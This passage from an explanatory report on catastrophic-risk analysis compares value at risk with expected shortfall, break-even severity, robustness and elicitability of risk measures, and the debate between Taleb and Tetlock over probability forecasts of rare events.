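Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed about a closely related problem, how to estimate the chance of extreme warming from published studies. Weitzman averaged the upper 5% levels of 22 studies and estimated a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 7 degrees of warming. Nordhaus objected that independent studies of the same quantity should be pooled like repeated measurements, which gives a narrower distribution than any of them alone. Weitzman answered that most climate scientists see the studies as different models, and that even a 2% chance of such warming would be disturbing. A median is a sensible summary if forecasts are noisy measurements of one quantity, because extreme values are then probably errors. But if the forecasts are rival models, the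 extreme one may be correct, and the mean accounts for that.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, treats estimates of how much good a donation does as noisy measurements of the same quantity. If the errors are normal and independent, his method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. For example, combining an estimate of 10 lives with a standard deviation of 5 and a speculative estimate of 1,000 lives with a standard deviation of 1,000 gives 10.02 lives. Treating the two as rival models with equal probability would give 505. In a more elaborate version with heavy tails, Karnofsky uses medians because the means are unrealistically high.

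Karnofsky mainly objects to an argument that draws a nearly certain conclusion from ignorance. Someone feels unable to put the probability that a charity will save $10^{50}$ lives below one in a million, multiplies, and concludes that a donation saves $10^{44}$ lives in expectation. This rule can't be applied consistently, because the probabilities of more than a million mutually exclusive claims would add up to more than 1. Karnofsky would pay a dollar for a reliable 10-in-$N$ chance of saving $N$ lives, however large $N$ is, but would not give a dollar to a stranger on the street who promises the same chance. A bound on utility cannot explain this difference, since the number of lives is the same in both cases. Giving less weight to unreliable estimates can explain it, but would also lead us to dismiss a real catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate well.

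The spread of the forecasts helps show how useful further research would be. Suppose a precaution is worthwhile only if the probability of a catastrophe exceeds 0.4%, and there is a one in ten chance that this probability is 5% and a nine in ten chance that it is practically zero. The mean is 0.5%, so the precaution is worth taking now, but research that revealed the true probability would have a nine in ten chance of showing that the precaution is unnecessary.

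### Decisions that do not require the expected loss

A decision-maker sometimes only needs to compare two options, which can be possible without knowing the expected loss of either. The easiest case is when one option's exceedance curve is never above the other's. The area under that curve is then no larger up to any cap, and the option is at least as good for everyone who prefers smaller losses, whether their utility is bounded or unbounded.

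Lipsitch and Galvani's argument against altering influenza viruses relies partly on comparing risky experiments with safer alternatives. They cite the Nuremberg Code, a 1947 statement of research ethics, which permits risky experiments only if no safer method would provide the same benefit. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, explains that Lipsitch and his co-authors want to judge an experiment by its marginal benefit over safer approaches. If a safer method provides the same knowledge, nobody has to estimate the size of a pandemic to reject the dangerous one. The dispute is then over whether safer methods can provide that knowledge. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) reports that 22 virologists announced their interest in making H7N9 bird flu transmissible between mammals and gave scientific reasons why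 the work was necessary.

A comparison is also possible if the options differ only by a limited amount. Nordhaus points out that the dismal theorem does not include policies. If no policy can stop the worst asteroids, they add the same loss to every option and should not affect the choice. Suppose a warning system can save at most 500 people in any catastrophe. Given the running record, its expected benefit in catastrophes is at most 1.487% of 500, or about 7.4 lives per incident, with 95% confidence. That limit holds even if a catastrophe could kill a billion people. For a measure that halves every loss, however, the expected benefit is half the expected loss and just as uncertain. Weitzman makes this point about climate targets, arguing that the difference in expected welfare between 500 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide may depend heavily on assumptions about extreme warming.

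Where neither shortcut works, an analyst can calculate how many people the average catastrophe would have to kill for a measure to break even. If a measure costs the equivalent of 10 lives per incident and halves the probability $p$ of a catastrophe, that number is $10/(0.5\,p)$.

| Probability of a catastrophe per incident | Break-even deaths in an average catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1.487% (upper confidence bound) | 1,345 |
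| 0.495% (posterior mean, uniform prior) | 4,040 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 million |

If no incident can kill more than 1,200 people, the measure is too expensive even at the upper confidence bound. No similar assumption about deaths would let us justify the measure from the record, because the record is consistent with a probability of zero. At probabilities below 1 in 400 million, the break-even loss exceeds the world's population.

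Break-even analysis also simplifies the choice of a prior. If the probability of a catastrophe is 0.495%, an analyst who is unsure whether it would kill 2,000 people or 2,999,000 only has to judge whether the probability of the larger figure is above about 1 in 1,500. Above that threshold, the measure's expected benefit exceeds its cost.

Suppose that the American pathogen research saves 1,000 lives a year. If a pandemic would kill 80 million people, expected deaths exceed the lives saved at any annual probability above 0.00125%, and Gryphon Scientific's entire range is above that threshold. If it would kill 4 million, expected deaths exceed the lives saved only above 0.025%, and the decision depends on where in Gryphon's range the true probability lies.

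## Should a risk measure ignore the most extreme losses or count them?

Regulators of banks and insurers have to tell each firm how much capital to hold against bad outcomes, even if nobody can estimate its expected loss reliably. They mostly use one of two measures. Value at risk is a quantile: at the 95% level, it is the smallest loss $x$ with an exceedance probability of at most 5%. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For a level $p$,

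$$\mathrm{VaR}_p = \min\{x : S(x)\le 1-p\}, \qquad \mathrm{ES}_p = \frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 \mathrm{VaR}_q\,dq.$$

Suppose the 11 deadliest of our 200 incidents killed 900, 700, 500, 400, 350, 300, 250, 220, 200, 180 and 150 people. The worst 5% are the first ten, which killed an average of 400 people each. The 95% value at risk is the eleventh-largest loss, 150 deaths. The table shows what happens if the deadliest incident kills 90,000 people instead of 900.

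| | Original record | Largest loss multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, 95% | 150 | 150 |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | 400 | 9,310 |
| Value at risk, 99% | 500 | 500 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | 800 | 45,350 |

Value at risk stays the same however large the largest loss becomes. Expected shortfall rises with it, because it includes the area under the exceedance curve beyond the value at risk:

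$$\mathrm{ES}_p = \mathrm{VaR}_p + \frac{1}{1-p}\int_{\mathrm{VaR}_p}^{\infty} S(x)\,dx.$$

Expected shortfall is never lower than the expected loss, so a valid upper bound on expected shortfall is also a valid upper bound on the expected loss. By the impossibility theorem, the record alone therefore cannot provide a useful upper bound on expected shortfall. However, the fifth-largest loss in the record, 350 deaths, can serve as an upper bound on the 95% value at risk. That bound is too low only if fewer than five of the 200 losses reach the true value at risk, which happens at most 2.6% of the time.

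Two hundred losses are too few to give a 95% upper bound on even the 99% value at risk, because there is a 13% chance that all of them fall below the true quantile. For the largest recorded loss to serve as that bound, the record would need 299 incidents, or 598 for the 99.5% value at risk.

### Robustness and subadditivity

A risk measure is subadditive if the figure for two merged portfolios is never higher than the sum of their separate figures. If a measure lacks this property, a firm could lower its capital requirement by splitting itself in two. Value at risk is not subadditive. Suppose two bonds each have an independent 4% chance of costing their holder 1,000 dollars. The 95% value at risk of each bond is zero, but the chance that at least one loses money is 7.8%, so the value at risk of the pair is 1,000 dollars. The expected shortfall at the same level is 800 dollars for each bond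 and 1,032 for the pair, less than the sum of 1,600.

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, showed that a weighted average of loss quantiles cannot be both subadditive and robust in Hampel's sense when it is estimated directly from the recorded losses. Robustness in this sense means that a small change in the distribution of losses has only a small effect on the estimates. It requires giving no weight to the most extreme quantiles, while subadditivity requires that the weight never decrease as losses get worse. Both conditions could hold only if every weight were zero, which is impossible because the weights in an average must sum to one.

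Expected shortfall gives equal weight to all quantiles beyond its level, so it is subadditive but not robust. Value at risk puts all its weight on one quantile, and estimates of it are robust if the exceedance curve has no flat stretch at that quantile's exceedance probability.

Cont and colleagues illustrate the difference with 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio at Société Générale. The 99% value at risk was 8.9 million dollars and the expected shortfall was 9.3 million. Adding one loss of 20 million would raise the expected shortfall by nearly 12%, but could move the value at risk only as far as the next larger recorded loss.

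The estimation method can matter more than the choice of measure. Cont and colleagues calculate the effect of adding one extreme loss to a large sample. When the measures are computed directly from the data, the effect on value at risk is bounded, while the effect on expected shortfall grows in proportion to the loss. If the analyst first fits a normal distribution, both effects grow with the square of the loss. Fitting our altered record with a mean-zero normal distribution, a common choice for short-term trading results, gives a 95% value at risk of about 10,500 deaths, which is higher than the expected shortfall computed directly from the record.

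As a compromise, Cont and colleagues suggest averaging value at risk over a range of levels that ends below 100%. This average is robust under their definition, which concerns large samples, but it can still be unstable in a short record. Averaging from the 95% to the 99.9% level gives about 390 deaths for our original record and 7,660 for the altered one. The largest of the 200 losses still has a large effect because leaving out the worst 0.1% removes only a fifth of its weight.

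They also question whether subadditivity is worth keeping. They cite Danielsson and others, who found that value at risk is subadditive in most practical applications, and Ibragimov and Walden, who showed that diversification can increase the risk of extreme losses when tails are very heavy. For two independent losses with the same power-law tail of index $\alpha$, extreme quantiles of the sum are about $2^{1/\alpha}$ times those of a single loss. This factor is 3 for the index of 0.63 that Cirillo and Taleb estimated for wars, whereas subadditivity allows at most 2. But with an index that low, expected shortfall is infinite unless losses have a cap, and if they do, the formula fails for quantiles near the cap.

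### Degrees of robustness

In *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures* (2012), Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle argue that Hampel's definition of robustness is unsuitable for measuring risk. Two distributions can be close in Hampel's sense and have completely different tails, so a measure that is robust by his definition has to be insensitive to the tail. Krätschmer and colleagues therefore rank measures on a scale of robustness instead of dividing them into robust and non-robust.

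They do this by changing what counts as a small change in the distribution. For nonnegative losses, they add a term for the difference in the average of $X^r$ to the Prokhorov distance $d$:

$$d_r(F,G) = d(F,G) + \frac{1}{r}\left|E_F(X^r)-E_G(X^r)\right|.$$

The larger $r$ is, the more weight the new distance gives to differences in the tails. The index of qualitative robustness is 1 divided by the smallest $r$ (strictly, the infimum) for which the measure is robust under that distance. It ranges from zero, for measures fully sensitive to the tail, to infinity, for measures that are robust in Hampel's sense.

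Krätschmer and colleagues show that the index cannot exceed 1 for any convex risk measure that depends only on the distribution of losses, a broad class that includes expected shortfall. Expected shortfall and the mean both reach this limit. The mean plus a multiple of the root-mean-square deviation above the mean has an index of one half, because it requires the average squared loss to be finite. Replacing value at risk with expected shortfall therefore loses some robustness, but no more than replacing it with the mean would.

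The index does not make expected shortfall easier to estimate from a sparse record. Adding the earlier 0.0005 chance of 8 billion deaths hardly changes the distribution in the Prokhorov distance, but changes it by about 4 million in the new distance with $r=1$. Because the two distributions no longer count as close, their expected shortfalls can differ greatly without violating robustness. But we still cannot tell from 200 incidents which distribution is correct. The theorems also apply only within sets of distributions whose tails satisfy a common limit, and that limit has to come from outside the record.

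### Backtesting and elicitability

Another objection to expected shortfall concerns backtesting, the comparison of past forecasts with the losses that followed. To rank forecasters, a regulator needs a scoring function that gives the best average score to whoever reports the true value. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a quantity elicitable if such a function exists. Squared error works for the mean. For the 95% value at risk, a suitable score penalizes a forecast by 0.95 for each death above it and 0.05 for each death below it. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that an unsuitable score can badly mislead regulators about which forecasts are better.

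Expected shortfall is not elicitable, which means that no scoring rule always gives the best average score to a forecast of its true value. Suppose every incident of one type kills 400 people, while incidents of another type kill 1,000 people with probability 2% and nobody otherwise. Both types have a 95% expected shortfall of 400 deaths. If such a scoring rule existed, a forecast of 400 would get the best average score for each type, and therefore also for an even mixture of the two. But the expected shortfall of the mixture is 520 deaths, because its worst 5% consists of a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 4% chance of 400.

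*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) bases the evaluation of forecasts on elicitability, which lets a regulator compare two methods by their average scores. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) proves that value at risk and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions, so a regulator can rank forecasters who report both. This greatly weakens the objection that expected shortfall cannot be backtested by that standard.

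Elicitability is also a poor guide to how much data is needed to compare forecasts. The mean is elicitable, but 90% of 200-incident records miss the outcome with 8 billion deaths. On those records, a forecaster who left that outcome out would get a better squared-error score than one who correctly included it.

### When firms optimise against the measure

Both sides of the robustness debate apply the two measures to the same portfolio, but in practice a firm chooses its portfolio with the regulator's measure in mind. Suppose a company with no other losses sells a contract that has a 0.9% chance of costing it 1 million dollars. The contract adds nothing to the company's 99% value at risk, and would add nothing even if the possible loss were 100 million. If the true probability is 1.1%, the value at risk jumps from zero to 1 million dollars. The 97.5% expected shortfall rises from 360,000 to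 440,000 dollars, in proportion to the probability.

In *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018) consider an investor who chooses the best position under an estimated model. They ask whether the position's measured risk changes only slightly if the true model is slightly different. For a large class of problems with a fixed budget, this holds for expected shortfall but not for value at risk. Positions that minimise value at risk have a jump in losses exactly at the chosen quantile, so a tiny error in the model can move the measure across the jump.

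In one of their examples, an investor faces a loss that follows an exponential distribution with an estimated rate of 1, and has a limited budget for insuring part of it. To minimise the 99% value at risk, the investor limits losses to 0.772 in all but the worst 1% of cases and leaves those cases uninsured. Under the estimated model, these are the cases with losses above 4.605. If the true rate is 0.999, such losses have a probability of 1.005%, and the value at risk rises from 0.772 to 4.61. A 0.1% error in the rate therefore multiplies the measured risk by about six and eliminates the benefit of the insurance.

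An investor who minimises the 97.5% expected shortfall with the same budget limits every loss to about 1.15. Their expected shortfall stays between 1.146 and 1.152 for any true rate from 0.1 to 1.5. Under the estimated model, the position that minimises value at risk has an expected shortfall of 2.7, more than twice as much.

More data does not solve this problem for value at risk. Embrechts and colleagues repeatedly estimated the rate from simulated samples, optimised the position, and compared its true risk with the risk under the fitted model. As the samples grew, the average squared error shrank for expected shortfall but not for value at risk. Even a very accurate estimate of the rate errs in the dangerous direction about half the time, and the jump in value at risk remains.

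Embrechts and colleagues prove that minimising value at risk has no solution if nothing limits the size of the position. The investor can lower the measure indefinitely by accepting ever larger losses in the cases it ignores in exchange for ever larger gains in the others. The researchers suggest that this incentive can explain why the investment strategies of many large banks failed in the 2008 crisis. Their theorems show that the incentive exists but don't measure how much it contributed to the crisis.

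The result for expected shortfall holds only if there is a limit on how fast losses can grow, and Embrechts and colleagues warn that minimising expected shortfall may be just as problematic if the true mean could be infinite. Their definition of robustness also does not limit how much the measured risk changes for a given error in the model. In one special case, value at risk meets this definition if the investor optimises for the worst model within a small distance of the estimated one, but the best position still has a small probability of a large loss.

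### What regulators require

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, moved from value at risk to expected shortfall in its 2016 market-risk standard. In European insurance regulation, the EU's Solvency II directive of 2009 uses value at risk, while the Swiss Solvency Test uses expected shortfall.

| Rules | Measure for the capital requirement | Level |
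|---|---|---|
| Basel market-risk standard, banks' own models | Expected shortfall | 97.5% |
| Solvency II | Value at risk over one year | 99.5% |
| Swiss Solvency Test | Expected shortfall over one year | 99% |

Basel's earlier measure was value at risk at the 99% level. For a normal distribution with mean zero, the old and new measures are nearly equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. With a power-law tail, the new measure is 1.26 times the old one at a tail index of 2, and 2.8 times at an index of 1.2. The Basel standard still uses value at risk for backtesting, where a supervisor can count how often losses exceed the forecast.

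Solvency II uses the loss that an insurer should exceed in at most one year out of 200. Bounding that loss from yearly results alone would take 598 years of data, so insurers have to rely on models. Choosing a quantile avoids the problem of an infinite mean, but estimating one this high still requires extrapolation.

### A threshold probability as a safety target

A safety target that limits the probability of a catastrophe is a limit on value at risk in another form. For any threshold $K$ and permitted probability $q$,

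$$P(X>K)\le q \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathrm{VaR}_{1-q}\le K.$$

A rule that an incident may have at most a 1% chance of killing more than 1,000 people therefore caps the 99% value at risk at 1,000 deaths. An operator can make the worst 1% of incidents much deadlier to save money elsewhere and still meet this target. A company can also meet a yearly target by splitting up. Two laboratories that each have an independent 0.6% chance of a catastrophe in a given year both comply with a 1% limit, but the chance of at least one catastrophe between them is about 1.2%.

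Setting limits at several thresholds makes it harder to hide risk in the most extreme losses. Suppose the permitted probability is 1% for more than 1,000 deaths and 0.1% for more than 10,000, and continues to fall tenfold with each tenfold increase in deaths, up to a billion. If deaths are capped at 8 billion, these limits keep the tail contribution to at most 610 deaths per incident, while the 1% limit alone would allow 80 million.

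An operator cannot use the incident record to confirm that it meets the limits at the higher loss thresholds. By the rule of three, confirming the limit of 1 in 100,000 for more than a million deaths would take about 300,000 incidents without a loss that large. The operator has to show by other means that such losses are impossible or extremely unlikely, for example by limiting how many people a single accident can reach.

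## Are probability forecasts of catastrophes useful without estimates of their size?

When an incident record is too short to show how likely the largest losses are, officials can ask people who have forecast other events well. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament to find such people. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe how their team won by training forecasters to avoid common biases, putting them into teams, moving the best into elite groups of "superforecasters", and using an algorithm to combine the individual forecasts.

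Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, called assessing extreme risks by probability alone a "masquerade". They consider exceedance probabilities "essentially useless for risk management purposes" and point out that insurers hedge with expected shortfall instead. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that they had never tried to estimate the tails of distributions, and Taleb and colleagues answered in 2023. An earlier paper by Taleb and Tetlock, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), distinguishes yes-or-no questions from exposures, where the loss depends on the size of the event. Tetlock now cites it as evidence that the two approaches complement each other, while Taleb thinks it shows "the exact opposite".

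### Probability multiplied by the threshold

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) mainly compares $G_K$ from the first section, which counts losses above $K$ in full, with $K \cdot S(K)$, which counts each of them as exactly $K$. The first quantity divided by the second is the mean loss in a catastrophe divided by the threshold. According to Taleb's theorem, this ratio tends to 1 for thin tails as $K$ rises, and to $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ for power-law tails with an index $\alpha$ above 1. The second limit is the Pareto mean from the section on extreme value theory, divided by $K$.

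For a standard normal distribution, the average loss above a threshold is about 1.4 times the threshold when the probability of exceeding it is 10%, 1.14 times at 1% and 1.06 times at 1 in 10,000. For a power law with an index of 1.1, it is 11 times the threshold at all three probabilities. In the power-law case, a forecaster can therefore give perfect probabilities and still understate the expected loss from these events elevenfold by multiplying each probability by the threshold.

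The ratio at a particular threshold can be far from its limit. For a log-normal distribution, the ratio also has a limit of 1, but approaches it slowly. If the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 2.6 at an exceedance probability of 1% and still 1.6 at one in a million. In the severe version of the earlier example, where a catastrophe kills 2,999,000 people, the ratio at 1,000 deaths is 2,999, even though that distribution has a maximum and therefore no heavy tail. An analyst needs the ratio at the chosen threshold, and that ratio depends on how severe catastrophes are.

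Taleb also uses the ratio to reinterpret psychological experiments in which people seem to overestimate the risk of floods, tornadoes and botulism. If respondents are thinking of how severe these events are, an inflated probability may reflect a reasonable estimate of expected harm. With a tail index of 1.16, which corresponds to the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, they could overstate the probability sevenfold for this reason. Severity can't explain why people also overweight small probabilities when the experimenter states the odds and offers a single fixed prize. Taleb accepts that result and objects only to extending it to risks of variable size.

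An investor who correctly predicts a fall in prices can still lose money by misjudging how the size of the fall will affect their positions. In 2007 the bank Morgan Stanley expected American house prices to fall and tried to hedge against it. According to Taleb, its positions gained from a mild decline but lost heavily in a severe one.

### When a heavier tail lowers the probability

Taleb's next example uses a log-normal distribution with a fixed mean and sets the threshold equal to that mean. Let both be 1,000 deaths, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss. A larger $s$ makes the tail heavier.

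| $s$ | Chance of more than 1,000 deaths | Expected deaths from losses above 1,000 | Chance of more than 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 691 | 1 in 6 million |
| 2 | 15.9% | 841 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 933 | 1 in 830 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 977 | 1 in 1,230 |

As the tail grows heavier, catastrophes become rarer but account for more of the deaths. Someone who tracked only the chance of exceeding 1,000 deaths would conclude that the risk had fallen by more than 90%.

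Taleb holds the total expected loss fixed, so it is 1,000 deaths in every row. He adds that the expectation can go to infinity while the probability goes to zero. This happens in the earlier example, where an outcome with probability $1/k$ kills $k^2$ people, but not in this one, where the expected deaths from catastrophes approach 1,000.

The last column weakens the argument against probability forecasts in general. The chance of more than 100,000 deaths is over 7,000 times as high in the third row as in the first, so a second question with a higher threshold would have revealed the heavier tail.

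### From a small error to an infinite one

In these examples the probabilities are exactly right. The 2023 reply by Taleb and colleagues contains a new result about probabilities that are slightly wrong. Suppose the tail follows a power law, $S(x) = (L/x)^\alpha$, where $L$ sets the scale. The loss with exceedance probability $p$ is then

$$K = L\,p^{-1/\alpha},$$

which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Now let $p$ be uncertain, with a Beta distribution, the family of priors used earlier, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Averaging $K$ over this distribution gives

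$$E(K) = \frac{L}{B(a,b)}\int_0^1 p^{\,a-1-1/\alpha}(1-p)^{b-1}\,dp,$$

where $B(a,b)$ is a constant. Near zero the integrand behaves like $p^{\,a-1-1/\alpha}$, and the area under such a curve is finite only if the exponent is greater than −1. The mean of $K$ is therefore finite only if

$$\alpha > \frac{1}{a}.$$

The error in $p$ has a finite mean and variance, but the corresponding loss can have an infinite mean. If $p$ is uniformly distributed ($a=b=1$), this happens whenever the tail index is 1 or less. Taleb and colleagues say the index is well below 1 for wars and pandemics, although the interval we saw for pandemics also includes values above 1.

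The condition eases quickly once catastrophes appear in the record. If the analyst starts from a uniform prior, each incident above the threshold adds 1 to $a$ and each other incident adds 1 to $b$. The table shows the effect for 200 incidents. Its last two columns give the mean of $K$ as a multiple of the loss at the average value of $p$.

| Catastrophes in 200 incidents | $a$ | Mean of $K$ is finite if $\alpha$ exceeds | Multiple for $\alpha=1.2$ | Multiple for $\alpha=0.63$ |
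|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | infinite |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 21 | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.1 |

A single catastrophe in the record makes the mean finite even for the index of 0.63 that Cirillo and Taleb estimated for wars. Incidents without a catastrophe don't affect whether the mean is finite, because the condition does not involve $b$. Even after a million such incidents and no catastrophes, the mean is finite only if the index is above 1.

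However, the mean of $K$ is not the expected loss. With an index of 0.63 and no cap, the expected loss is infinite in every row of the table. Conversely, under the Jeffreys prior, a record with no catastrophes has $a=\tfrac12$, so an index of 1.5 gives an infinite mean for $K$ but a finite expected loss.

The result also does not apply to a forecasting question that states its threshold. If the question is whether an incident will kill more than 1,000 people, the threshold $K$ is known, and an error of one percentage point in the probability remains just that. Taleb and colleagues have in mind events without a stated size, such as "a war", which might kill 200 people or a million. Their result is also relevant to value at risk, where a regulator fixes the probability and the analyst finds the loss, although even there a cap on deaths keeps the mean finite.

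### What the tournament measured

Tetlock and colleagues reply that IARPA wanted better answers to questions that would soon be settled, so that forecasters could learn from their mistakes. The organisers chose events that question writers judged 10% to 90% likely, such as the collapse of the Assad government in 2013 or casualties in a naval clash in the South China Sea. They avoided questions that nearly everyone would get right, such as whether more than 100 million people would die in a nuclear war the next day.

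The tournament scored forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. On more than 400 questions over four years, the average scores of Tetlock's project were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

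That is strong evidence of skill at forecasting moderately likely events, and Tetlock and colleagues do not claim more. They expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody has tested how rare events must be before the benefit disappears.

They roughly estimate that superforecasters who catch half of all real threats raise false alarms in 16% of cases where there is no threat, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. If half of all cases are real threats, these figures imply that about three in four of the superforecasters' alarms are genuine. If only one case in 10,000 is a real threat, about one alarm in 3,200 is genuine, or one in 6,200 for ordinary forecasters, even if their skill carries over unchanged. Acting on a superforecaster's alarm in that case is worthwhile only if the harm is more than 3,200 times the cost of a response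 that would fully prevent it, so the decision requires some estimate of the harm's size.

Tetlock and colleagues' best argument is that Taleb's alternative needs probabilities too. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo want precaution only against systemic risks that can multiply, and admit that some risk claims are frivolous, so someone has to decide which ones are. Opponents of genetically modified crops and of the Large Hadron Collider have both described routes to global disaster, and acting on every such story would let anyone veto any technology. Dismissing a story as too far-fetched is a judgment about its probability, even if nobody states a number. Ezra Karger, an economist who works with Tetlock, makes a similar point in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, but adds that forecasting should not be the only approach.

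Better forecasts of small events could also give early warning of large ones. Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if the estimated probability of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10% in intelligence briefings. Taleb and colleagues ask what difference it makes to refine the estimated probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%.

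The break-even severity of a precaution, the loss above which it is worth taking, is inversely proportional to the probability of the catastrophe. A rise in probability from 1% to 10% therefore lowers it to a tenth, but a rise from 15% to 17% lowers it by only 12%. If estimates of the severity range over a factor of 1,000, a tenfold change will often affect the decision, but a 12% change rarely will.

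### Forecasts at several thresholds

The expected loss is the area under the exceedance curve, so forecasts at every threshold determine it. Taleb accepts this but objects that replicating an open-ended loss would take infinitely many yes-or-no bets, which would turn a prediction market into an ordinary financial market. A death toll is a whole number with an upper limit, so a finite number of bets can replicate it, and far fewer can approximate it well.

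As with the safety limits in the last section, probabilities at several thresholds put a far lower upper limit on the tail contribution than a single probability does. Forecasts also set a lower limit, because the probability of exceeding any size between two thresholds is at least the forecast at the higher one. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of more than 1,000 deaths at 0.5% and divides it by ten for each tenfold increase in deaths, up to a billion. With a cap of 8 billion, the tail contribution is then between 27 and 305 deaths per incident, whereas the first forecast alone allows anything from zero to 40 million. With twice as many thresholds along the same power law, the range narrows to between 44 and 148.

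This precision depends on very small probabilities being right. If the forecaster had put the chance of more than a billion deaths at one in a million instead of 5 in a billion, the tail contribution would be at least 1,000 deaths, because the curve would have to stay at or above one in a million up to a billion deaths. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo prefer to estimate the tail index and extrapolate, but that also relies on small probabilities no one has observed. In the running record, the 20 losses above 100 deaths gave an interval of 0.67 to 1.73 for the tail index.

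In a 2022 tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence, using two thresholds. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of all people within five years, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the organisers. The table's median forecasts for the period to 2100 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The last two rows are calculated from these medians as if each column were one person's forecast.

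| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Chance of extinction | 1% | 6% |
| Expected share of humanity killed, from the first forecast alone | 0.9–9% | 2–20% |
| Expected share killed, from both forecasts | 1.8–9% | 7.4–20% |

The second forecast doubles the lower limit for superforecasters and almost quadruples it for experts. It also shows that the two groups disagree about severity, because their forecasts differ by a factor of 2.2 for a catastrophe but by a factor of six for extinction. Even with one forecast, the range is fairly narrow because the cap is only ten times the threshold, compared with 8 million times in the running record.

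Forecasters could also state a whole distribution directly. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* recommends combining experts' distributions instead of their single best guesses. It finds that adding experts can make a combination of best guesses worse but improves a combination of distributions.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The usual scores give forecasters little incentive to get small probabilities right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical set of 50 questions about events with a 50% base rate and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly and guesses on the others gets a Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the others gets about 0.1, which is better.

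Tetlock and colleagues suggest a logarithmic score for tail risks, which gives a penalty of $-\ln p$ if an event with forecast probability $p$ happens. If a catastrophe occurs, the penalty is 13.8 for a forecast of 1 in a million and 9.2 for a forecast of 1 in 10,000, while their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.999998 and 0.9998. But this difference appears only after a catastrophe. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000 per incident, there is a 98% chance that 200 incidents pass without a catastrophe, and the forecast of 1 in a million then scores better under both rules.

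The 2022 tournament had a similar result. After 38 of its 172 questions had been settled, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that individual forecasters had failed to beat an algorithm that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

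AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an event to which superforecasters had given a probability of only 2.3% and experts 8.6%. This surprise alone is little evidence that the forecasts were poor, since about one in 43 events given a 2.3% probability should occur. But superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the outcomes observed on four AI benchmarks. These outcomes all reflect the same rapid progress, so they are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be.

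The settled questions also support Taleb's point that errors in quantities can be much larger than errors in probabilities. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 0.60 million tonnes, 60 times the actual amount.

Asking forecasters for whole distributions does not guarantee that they will estimate the tails more accurately. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which experts and superforecasters predicted AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. The actual scores fell in "the far right tail" of their distributions. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

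Forecasts can also be too high. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examines 202 forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus. Among events they gave a 25% probability, those with a fixed date happened 23.2% of the time, while those that could happen at any time before a deadline happened only 17.1% of the time. The paper suggests impatience as the cause, since a question with a deadline can close early only if the event occurs. Most questions about catastrophes have deadlines, so their forecasts may be too high for the same reason, although the bias at 25% may not be the same at 1 in 10,000.

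### Disagreement about the long run

Accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whose long-term estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of risk by 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, hardly moved either group's estimates toward the other's. They acknowledge that even skilled forecasters may have limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

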